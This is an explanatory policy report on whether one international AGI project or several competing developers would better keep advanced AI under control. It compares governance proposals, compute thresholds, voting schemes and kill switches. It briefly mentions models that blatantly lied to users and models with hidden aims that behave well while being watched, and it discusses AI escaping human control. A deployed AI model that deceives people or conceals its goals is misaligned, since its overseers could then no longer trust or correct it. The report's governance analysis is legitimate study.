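# One global AI project or many competing developers: which gives better control over advanced AI?

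## What is being compared, and who builds frontier AI now

This report compares how well advanced artificial intelligence could be controlled if one global project built it or if many competing developers did. Supporters of a single project want many states to govern it together and to ban the same work everywhere else. Others would leave the work to several developers, who can compete with and check one another. Intermediate options include national projects, alliances and common rules of varying strictness. Competing companies now build the most capable systems and no global project exists, but nobody has deliberately chosen this arrangement.

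Control here means that people can correct an AI system that behaves in ways they did not intend, and can also correct whoever runs it, whether that is a company's board, a president or an international council. An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as new models come out. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

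Training such systems takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield based his proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) on this need for compute. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as for GPT-2. Work on that scale needs large, visible buildings, and many steps of the chip supply chain depend on just one to three capable companies. Belfield therefore defined frontier AI partly as the models trained with the most compute, and pointed to a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations above which governments would look more closely.

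That threshold now looks like a poor guide to capability. The Chinese reviewer 有机大橘子 (2026) writes in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* that Anthropic has said most of this year's training of its Claude models stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Claude models are among the strongest in the world. Belfield had noted that better algorithms would weaken the case for his scheme. Compute still matters, but a regulator who watched only the biggest training runs could miss some of the most capable models.

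Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The Chinese developer MiniMax says its M4 model has 2.74 trillion of them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so a single theft can give it to a second organisation. Some developers give their weights away. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced in October that it would publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. More organisations can therefore have a frontier model than train one.

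### Three questions in one

"One project or many" combines three questions whose answers can vary independently: how many projects there are, who owns them, and how many authorities make the rules.

Under Belfield's regulatory proposal, many developers would remain separate and could keep competing, but they would follow one set of rules. Each company would tell its government before a frontier training run, report on its security and its large data centres, and share the results of safety tests. Later, companies might also need a regulator's approval before starting a run. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, would align the national regimes and monitor compliance. States without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips, which would give them a reason to comply.

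A single project can be private. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) sketches a publicly traded American firm that he calls AGI Corp. People and governments around the world would buy its shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Friendly governments would help it pull ahead with subsidies and rules that hold back its competitors, some of which it might buy. The US government would regulate the firm and could halt development until the firm met safety standards. Bostrom also describes a version with several such companies, which is closer to present conditions, and doesn't favor either version.

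It also matters which countries a single project would include. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of Western developers only. Because China would remain outside, the merger could end a race among American companies but leave the race between America and China in place. Arguments for or against that merger therefore don't automatically apply to a project that includes China.

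### The range of arrangements

Lightly regulated companies are at one end of the range. Each decides what to train, how much to spend on safety and when to release a model, subject mainly to the laws that apply to any business.

The next option is companies competing under a common rule. The rule might require only reports, or it might cap how much compute any developer may use. One government could impose it on the companies in its territory, or many governments could agree on it by treaty. Two people who both favour "regulated competition" may therefore want very different things.

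In a national project, one government runs the work itself or directs the companies that do it. It is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Bostrom describes an AI version in which a US project would compete with a matching one in China. In that case, nationalisation would leave the world with at least two state-backed projects.

An allied project pools the resources of several friendly states, usually with the United States in the lead. Belfield proposes such a partnership between governments and companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well and later absorb its members' remaining projects. He puts agreements with adversaries last, so they would be outside the project for most of its early life.

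The most centralised option is a single global project, governed by many states, that alone would be allowed to train frontier AI. Writers often take CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the satellite organisation Intelsat as models for international projects. The ban on training elsewhere matters as much as the laboratory, because without it the laboratory would be one more competitor, and perhaps a slow one. Bostrom doubts that international organisations could run a project able to keep up.

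The number of projects tends to fall along this range, but the limits on them don't necessarily get stricter. Several companies under a demanding treaty could face tighter limits than a national project that answers only to its country's president. AGI Corp doesn't fit neatly into any of the five positions, since it is one project with private owners and foreign shareholders.

### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

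Companies build frontier AI now. Bostrom observed in 2025 that, as far as the public knew, no government or international organisation was running a frontier project, and that is still the case.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, is a useful measure of how the companies compare. It combines nine tests, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Since October, tests with private questions or withheld answers have made up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for the tests.

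Three American companies lead Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 62, five points above the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon follows with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

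Four points is a small gap. In October's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 points at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, so the effort setting can matter far more than which of the three companies made the model. The order also changes quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 led on 27 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day later (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and by 17 November Anthropic and OpenAI both had newer models ahead of it. Rankings also differ between benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, but judged it weak at software engineering.

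Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, are the other large American developers. In late October neither had a model above 50 on the index, though both beat Google's best model at the time on one test of office-style knowledge work.

The strongest Chinese models are MiniMax M4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both score 47 points on Artificial Analysis, 18 behind Anthropic and 14 behind Google, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also train large models. Including these three, the field has about ten companies. Belfield thought international governance would have to cover five to ten.

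It is harder to tell how far behind the Chinese companies are. When Artificial Analysis replaced its old index with the current one in October, the gap between the overall leader and the best model with open or promised-open weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. The harder tests evidently exposed weaknesses that the old ones had missed, but a gap that can quadruple when the tests change is an unreliable basis for policy. Followers can also improve quickly. MiniMax's current model scores 28 points higher on the index than its previous one, M3, which scores 19. The size of the gap matters because, as Forethought argues, a country with a comfortable lead has less reason to race and more room to slow down at a dangerous moment.

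### Four risks

The first risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. Competition can increase this risk by leaving developers less time for safety work. Forethought worries most about the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when a pause might be especially valuable but a close rival would make pausing hard.

Misuse after theft or spread is a different problem, because the AI may do exactly what its user wants. A criminal group or a hostile state could steal a capable model's weights, or download them if someone has published them, and use the model to make cyber-weapons or biological weapons.

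Power concentration means that a small group gains so much economic, political or military power that others can no longer check it. At the extreme, the people who control the most advanced AI could use it to take over a government and stay in power.

Another risk is war between states. A government may fear that its rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and act before that happens. Forethought gives the example that China might respond to a merger of American projects by blockading Taiwan, the centre of advanced chip-making.

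The same change can reduce one of these risks while increasing another. If the United States merged its leading AI companies into one project, they would no longer have to race each other, which should help with loss of control. But the merger would also increase power concentration. It would remove the outside experts who have the skill and motive to expose a competitor's wrongdoing. Without domestic rivals, the project would also have less need to sell its best systems, so a few people could keep them for themselves.

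The effect on the other risks is less clear. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would be a more valuable target. Pooling American compute might lengthen the lead over China and make it easier to slow down later. It might equally prompt China to merge its own developers and speed up, which would bring back the pressure on safety that the merger was meant to relieve.

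A government could also reduce racing without a merger, by regulating companies that stay separate. Forethought thinks such regulation is fairly feasible and leans, with considerable uncertainty, against merging the Western projects, mainly because it worries about power concentration. Someone who accepted the same trade-offs but had less faith in regulation, and thought loss of control was a much more likely disaster than power concentration, could reasonably favor a merger.

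## The case for one international project

Supporters of a single project want it mainly because slowing down would delay its work without letting a rival get ahead. A developer with close rivals loses ground whenever it stops to study a dangerous model.

Supporters of a single project think time would matter most during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which speed up the next round of progress. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that even the ability to pause for a few months then could be hugely valuable. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, he argues that a month gained then is worth more than a month gained today, because AI systems that can do research will provide far more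 labour for safety work than people can now. He thinks these systems wouldn't need to be perfectly trustworthy, because people could control AI researchers of roughly human ability, or pay them.

A large lead should also give other developers less to gain from neglecting safety. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that a small project far behind the leader couldn't catch up even if it ignored safety completely. He also wants to pool scarce talent, because the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one developer now, and it may not be the one with the most capable models.

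At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all the other big companies agreed to one. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI came near (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). He risks little by saying this while no such agreement is in sight, but his answer fits the claim that rivalry, more than indifference, keeps the companies from slowing down.

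### Why several governments

The other half of the case concerns whose instructions AGI would follow. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the fact that whoever builds the first AGI must decide this. By default, the project's governing board would have final authority. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its board would become something like a world government, even if nobody had planned that.

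On this view, the rules for running the project are in effect a constitution, and it would be unwise to leave them to one company or one president. If several democracies sat on the board and one turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. Each would also insist on checks from the start because it would fear being dominated by the rest.

MacAskill also argues that because few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, a group of them is safer than one picked at random. Suppose, for illustration, that each of nine leaders independently had a one-in-ten chance of wanting such power. The chance that a majority did would be under one in a thousand. But this protection exists only where the group actually makes the decisions, and real leaders influence one another, so their aims are not independent as the calculation assumes.

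Forethought defends stopping at democracies on the grounds that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going on to include all eight billion adds comparatively little. This doesn't address how the coalition would treat the people it doesn't represent. Brundage makes a broader moral argument that, because superhuman AI would put everyone at risk, the project should answer to everyone and share its benefits with them. MacAskill concedes that his own list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give several governments a real say.

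In 2024 Forethought leaned against merging the Western projects, largely from fear of concentrated power. MacAskill's tentative support for an international project depends on several governments being in charge, and it has weakened since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. Both changes weaken the case for a central project. If progress is gradual, a pause of a few months is less valuable and governments have longer to react. The drawbacks he lists, such as bureaucracy, slower innovation and abuse of power, then matter more.

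### From a shared laboratory to a monopoly

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in *A CERN for AI and the global governance* that he first proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017. Several more detailed plans had appeared by 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described four possible bodies, including an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers and engineers together to work on safety. This shared laboratory could have existed alongside AI companies.

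In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with an immediate moratorium on such work everywhere else. They wanted control to begin before training because a system might improve too quickly during training for an audit of the finished model to help.

The moratorium would have applied to training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 20 times that many to train GPT-4, so no company could have trained another model on that scale. Member states would have required cloud providers to block large training runs, checked one another's enforcement, and restricted exports of AI chips to countries that refused to join.

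The consortium would have worked slowly by design. Its researchers would have started with models at about the level of GPT-4, looked for architectures they could prove safe, and moved to more capable models only if they succeeded. Otherwise, they would have stopped and waited for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) proposed combining the same consortium with a global cap on compute, so that the consortium's staff could study dangerous systems without having to race anyone.

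Like Belfield, Hausenloy and colleagues recognized that better algorithms would undermine a compute threshold, and they proposed lowering it over time. They also acknowledged that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one institution. They suggested a compromise, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would sacrifice some security and control. They did not address political feasibility, and nobody has built the consortium.

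Many proposals under the CERN label now have little to do with a monopoly. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European research institution for trustworthy AI, following a call from European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* addresses "bridge powers", countries that could work together before they become more dependent on others for AI. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that share the label but differ in purpose. The post argues that the version politicians might fund is a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leaders. Such a laboratory might be worthwhile for other reasons, but it wouldn't give anyone more time without a ban on training elsewhere.

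### Intelsat for AGI

One of the most concrete recent plans is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. The AGI project would start among allied countries, with the aim of becoming the only one in the world. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains the central bargain, in which other countries get real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs the project day to day.

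The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share sensitive intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

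Members would pay for the project by buying equity, and votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Not clearly stated |
| Available to other buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably stayed out of frontier training and didn't attack members. It would then receive part of the reserved 10% of equity, half of which would be divided equally among countries and half by population. It would also get cheap access to some models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

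All members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A developer would need the project's approval to train a model above it, and would have to accept oversight to ensure that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. Belfield's 2024 forecasts put training runs for the GPT-5 generation of models between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so this threshold could exempt that whole generation from the ban. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved and as it learned more about what AI systems can do.

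The project would hire one or more existing companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the technical work, and would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would gladly accept because he thinks a decisive lead would let the project stop and start development when it needed to.

The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

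### How the votes would work

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the shares, could pass them even if every other member objected.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, including decisions about what values and limits to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. To deploy a new model, for example, the United States would need six of the nine founders to agree, so it would have to persuade at least five others. It would also need 66.7% of the votes, 14.7 points more than its own 52%. The other eight founders hold 15 points between them, so if they all agreed, the total would be 67%, barely enough. If one refused and the eight had equal holdings, the total would drop to about 65%, and the United States would need to get the rest from other countries with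 voting shares.

This example assumes that the total stays at 100 even if some shares carry no vote, which the proposal doesn't specify. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale and their shares weren't counted, 77 voting shares would remain. The American 52 would then be 67.5% of the votes, more than two-thirds. The only remaining limit on the United States would be its need for five other founders.

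The draft treaty in the appendix includes the requirement for two-thirds of votes but not the founders' condition. This may be an oversight, but read literally, and with company shares excluded, the draft would let the United States make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

Under the founders' condition, any four founders could block a major decision, and so could the United States alone. China could join and buy shares, but even if it bought all 23%, it would not have the third of the votes needed for a veto.

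The list of major decisions doesn't include starting or pausing a training run. A safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes would govern development, but within that policy the United States could apparently decide alone whether to continue. That is awkward for a plan whose main attraction is the ability to pause. The other governments could more easily stop the project from using a model than from training one.

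Two technical safeguards are meant to make up for this. The project would keep half its data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have kill switches. If an American government tried to seize the project after AGI was built, another founder could shut the machines down. MacAskill admits in the footnotes to Forethought's newsletter edition that the United States might well refuse these terms. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

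As a second safeguard, the project would encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is a point on a curve and each founder receives a different point on it. For nine founders and a threshold of six, the curve would be a polynomial of degree five. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five points leave every possible key equally likely.

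The mathematics is old and reliable, but it protects the weights only while they are locked, and people have to unlock them to use the model. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible". The scheme also doesn't match the voting rule, because six founders could unlock the weights without American consent, even though major decisions require it. American negotiators would probably object to this.

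### How an allied project compares with the alternatives

Belfield offers a direct comparison of private, national and US-led allied projects. He ranks them on seven criteria:

| Criterion | Allied project | National project | Private project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | best | middle | worst |
| Safety | best | middle | worst |
| Avoiding a hostile race | best | worst | middle |
| Low risk of war | best | worst | middle |
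| Low risk of misuse by its owner | best | worst | middle |
| Security against theft | middle | best | worst |
| Feasibility | worst | middle | best |

An allied project would be more legitimate than a company or a single country's project because several elected governments would answer for decisions that affect everyone. A company could offer little guarantee that it would share the benefits, and a single country would still be deciding for the rest of the world. On safety, Belfield thinks market competition, shareholders and limited cash push companies to release systems quickly. A national project would face similar pressure to stay ahead of other countries, but an allied one should have a clearer lead.

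The national project does worse on his next three criteria. Other states would fear that its government might use advanced AI against them, and might respond by racing or threatening force. The project would also give one government great power, which it could misuse at home. A surprise attack would be harder to prepare in an allied project, because several governments and companies would have to agree to keep it secret.

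A national project is the most secure option because a government can impose strict vetting and doesn't have to trust foreign partners. Private projects already exist, which makes them the most feasible.

Belfield ranked the options by judgement, without measurements or a survey, and presents the ranks as a contribution to an unsettled debate. The ranks also don't show how far apart the options are. The allied project has five of the seven first places, but a reader who thought it had almost no chance of happening could accept every rank and still prefer another option.

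Several of those first places depend on the allies having real influence, yet Belfield doesn't expect them to have formal votes. He thinks voting would risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. The American government would probably make the decisions after informing and consulting its partners, who could object or leave.

The allies' threat to leave is serious while the project still needs Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips. That threat would be much weaker after the project had built a superintelligence, especially if the computing clusters were in the United States under American security, as Belfield suggests. MacAskill's kill switches are meant to give the allies some leverage at that stage.

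The two also differ on how to make the project the only one at the frontier. Belfield would control who gets the newest chips rather than ban private frontier training. Chip makers would sell these chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, which could then pass older chips on to licensed users. Other developers could keep working with smaller models. He acknowledges that this would cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one and probably reduce the variety of approaches.

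His table has no column for a project that includes China. He considers that option neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses that particle physics lacks and the risk of espionage would be too high. His ranking is therefore evidence about an alliance and not directly about a single global project.

### A global project as the way out of a halt

Other supporters of central control would restrict frontier development first and consider a joint project later. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such restrictions should end. Finke assumes that NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute that anyone may use for training. One possible condition for raising the cap is the creation of a global AI project, which would get more freedom to train while everyone else stayed under the original limit.

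Finke judges each candidate on four points: whether it tracks the real level of risk, whether states can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. The global project rates medium on tracking risk, low on sovereignty and precedent, and high on verification, since everyone could see whether the project existed. The project would let people who no longer had to race decide whether to go further, but that alone wouldn't make AI safe, because they would still have to work out when it was safe to do so.

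The low rating for sovereignty comes with a warning that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single state that had signed the agreement. Finke therefore thinks few governments would want to create one. If the restrictions could end only when the project existed, they might last long after the danger had passed. That risk would be greater if the project had to include a particular country, because that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

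Finke instead recommends an agreement that would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. Those conditions would have to deal with catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the signatories couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre.

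### Allies or China, now or later

People who want one project disagree about whether China belongs in it. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the United States and China jointly championing their consortium. Belfield would exclude China, and MacAskill would invite it to join without a founder's powers. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies would be easier to create than a project led by the United Nations, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and would avoid deadlock in the Security Council. But he recognises that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

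How long an allied project could pause and still stay ahead depends on the size of its lead. Finke assumes that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. With that lead, the project could pause for a few months and remain in front, but it would use up much of its advantage. A second pause would be harder unless larger training runs or chip controls had widened the gap again.

The case for including China also depends on its intentions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. If they are right, an American-led project that trained models at ten times the usual scale could start the race its founders hoped to win safely. If China is going to race anyway, excluding it does less harm.

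The consortium proposal of 2023 contains a possible compromise. Many countries could take part in the moratorium while a smaller group did the most sensitive research. China could then help verify that nobody outside the project was training frontier models, but would not receive the project's secrets. It would still have to trust the people inside the laboratory, which would be difficult for a rival.

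The other disagreement is about timing. MacAskill wants to begin fairly soon because a decisive lead is becoming more expensive and might become unaffordable. If the trend he cites continues, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a run ten times larger would cost $10 trillion.

People who want to halt development first see less reason to build the dangerous system at all. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states ban training above a compute threshold, monitor chips and inspect one another. It argues that containing dangerous capabilities may be prohibitively difficult, and that avoiding the training would be far easier. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* proposes starting with binding red lines and then creating an inspection body. The post accepts that a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would improve safety,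 but considers it unrealistic, partly because of their leaders' egos.

A single global project is a worldwide halt with one exemption, so either plan would require governments to track chips and detect secret training. But if the project started building now, its researchers would keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, and if those methods leaked, others could build stronger models without exceeding the compute limit. Advocates of a halt want to restrict this kind of research too, to keep such methods from spreading. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such restrictions, which might let companies keep serving their existing models but would require them to stop frontier research.

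## The case for several competing companies

Defenders of competing companies accept that rivalry can make developers careless, but they worry more about a developer with no rivals. Few people outside it would have the skill to find its mistakes or the power to resist it.

When several companies work at the frontier, engineers at one can test another's models and gain by publishing the faults they find. Customers who distrust a developer can buy from a competitor, and a researcher whose managers ignore a warning can move to another laboratory. If one company chooses a poor safety method, the others don't have to copy it. Governments can use regulation to limit the harm from companies racing each other. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recommends spreading powerful AI among several holders so that each can check the others, but warns that this has dangers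 too. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which defends a world with many AI powers, lists some of them: more groups could launch devastating biological or cyber attacks, and anyone who held an AGI might attempt a takeover.

Customers can only punish a company for faults they notice and care about. A reader of Forethought's paper on merging the Western projects pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the reader, had switched to those models anyway because they were more capable. A model with hidden aims might also behave well in everyday use, giving its customers no reason to leave.

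### One bad system or one good one

The claim that one developer's mistakes need not affect everyone is harder to defend. Another critic of the paper compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. If each project independently had a 5% chance of building a system that escapes control, the chance that at least one of five projects would do so is about 23%.

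A defender of having several projects replied that one good developer might make the others safer. It could share a reliable way to make AI systems follow human intentions, or produce experimental evidence of danger so clear that every developer had to respond. If each project independently has a 40% chance of such a success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 92%.

Both calculations are correct, and which one matters depends on whether a single failure is enough to cause a disaster or a single success is enough to prevent one. The critic thought attack was easier than defence, so a safe system built three months before a dangerous one would help little, and doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. The defender guessed that the good developer matters more now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman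 and can design weapons that could end the world. Having several developers might therefore be better now but worse later.

Real developers copy one another's methods, so their failures and successes aren't independent. Extra projects therefore change both chances by less than these figures suggest. A single project would probably also build more than one system, but its advantage is that one group of people could decide to stop.

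### What a merger of Western projects would change

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote Forethought's paper in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. They use "merger" to mean either combining the existing projects or closing all but the leader, with heavy US government involvement. They use "Western" to mean mostly American, partly because they assume that AGI will arrive too soon for a developer outside the United States and China to build it.

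Hadshar and Davidson are fairly confident that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation might have slowed the separate companies anyway. They are also confident that a merger would concentrate power, but how much would depend on the project's design. For example, the government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could bar the project from political lobbying or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson trust these limits less than competition, because a government can reverse a policy, while a company with rivals has to keep its customers to survive.

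It is unclear whether a merger would increase or reduce racing with China. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas might cancel the advantage of pooled compute, and even with a longer lead, the merged project might not pause. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to defend slowing down at the crucial moment. The effect on theft is equally uncertain.

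They tentatively oppose a merger because they think its safety benefits would be small, and smaller still after China responded, while the danger from concentrated power would be large. They have seen no plan that would reliably stop a merged project from ignoring the checks on it once it was powerful enough to do so. They are more sure that nobody should be confident a merger would be good than they are of their own conclusion.

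Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project can be made secure enough. China might lack the chips to respond, in which case a merger would lengthen the lead and reduce racing. Someone might design effective safeguards against a coup. They may also have weighed the risks wrongly. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field estimate, and they haven't modelled the tradeoff between that risk and the risk of dictatorship.

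The most serious doubt is whether governments can write and enforce good rules for racing companies. If they can't, keeping the companies separate is much worse than the paper supposes. Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, found little sign of such rules 18 months after the paper appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes a handful of companies racing one another while two superpowers do the same, with only money and physical limits constraining either race.

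But a government that can't regulate a few companies may not govern a single project well either. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that good versions of both arrangements depend on the US government doing a good job, so it is likely that either both are possible or neither is. It is therefore misleading to compare well-regulated companies with a badly run monopoly, or the reverse. They also think that getting a good version of either arrangement matters much more than whether there is one project or several.

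The urn critic argued that regulation strict enough to work would amount to centralisation anyway, because one authority would decide who could train which models. But unlike a single global project, a regulator can forbid a training run without owning the finished model, so it can't use the model to rule. If the regulator fails, several companies remain, and a later government can try again. That advantage matters little if the failure lets a company racing its competitors build an AI nobody can control.

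The number of competitors also matters. In a later exchange about Forethought's paper, one defender of its conclusion had become more worried about racing and now thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### From a Western merger to a global project

Much of this reasoning assumes that China stays outside the merger. The main reason to think a merger would leave racing as bad as before is that it would provoke China to build a rival, and a global project that included China would not do that. Regulation is also a weaker alternative to a global project, because no government can regulate both American and Chinese companies. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge in a footnote that a merger would bring larger benefits if the Western projects were spread over more countries, because regulators would struggle to control racing across borders.

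According to the same footnote, such a merger would also do more harm because it would concentrate more power. This concern is even stronger for a single global project, which would have no outside rival. An American monopoly would still face Chinese competitors, and people abroad might be able to buy Chinese models. A global project could therefore do more to reduce racing than a Western one, but it would also be more dangerous if its governors abused it. The paper's conclusion about Western projects doesn't settle whether that benefit would outweigh the danger.

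### Will development end in one project anyway?

Hadshar and Davidson don't think a single AI project is inevitable. They agree that if it were, governments should start designing a good one, which is the argument some people make for an early merger.

One argument for inevitability is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Their answer is that rising costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can divide the revenue and both make money. Suppose total revenue is 100 and each firm must pay for its own training:

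| Training cost per firm | Profit of a single firm | Profit of each of two firms | Profit of each of three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 10 | −7 |
| 60 | 40 | −10 | −27 |

If training costs 40, a second firm has a reason to enter but a third doesn't. If it costs 60, the first firm is safe from competition. In general, n equal firms can survive only if total revenue is more than n times the cost of training.

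The example assumes that revenue stays at 100 when a competitor arrives. A reader of Forethought's paper objected that competition among similar models has driven prices down to about the cost of running them. If a second firm's arrival cut total revenue from 100 to 70, each firm would receive 35 and lose money even at the lower training cost. A second training run also costs another 40 without necessarily producing anything new, so a single firm could be the cheapest arrangement. Hadshar and Davidson reply that markets don't always end up with the cheapest arrangement, that competition may produce enough innovation to pay for the duplication, and that antitrust law works against monopolies.

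At the end of 2026, the frontier looks more like their forecast than a monopoly. Three American companies lead and are nearly level, and about ten companies worldwide train large models. This is weak evidence about AGI, though, because investors can pay for years of losses in the hope of later profits, and the weaker developers may be spending far less than the leaders. Costs are still rising, too. If the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as the trend MacAskill cites implies, three equal competitors would together need more than $3 trillion in revenue to cover one run each.

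An intelligence explosion could also lead to a single project, by giving the first company to automate AI research a decisive strategic advantage. Hadshar and Davidson take this possibility very seriously but think governments could prevent it. They suggest outside oversight of how the leading company trains and uses its models, and a requirement that it sell cheap access to models close to its best. The company might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as its best model.

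They think such measures could make the risk very low if governments carried them out well. However, a government would need to impose them before the leading company became strong enough to refuse, and selling model weights would give more people the chance to steal or misuse them.

The last argument is that national security will lead the US government to take over. Hadshar and Davidson expect heavy government involvement but point out that governments often work with several private companies at once, as they do with defence contractors.

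### The people a single project would attract

Owen Cotton-Barratt objects to a single project for reasons that don't depend on its efficiency. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024), he compares it to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even people who want to use it well. He thinks gathering enough power to take over the world would be wrong whatever the intention, because everyone else would then live at the project's mercy, even if it treated them well.

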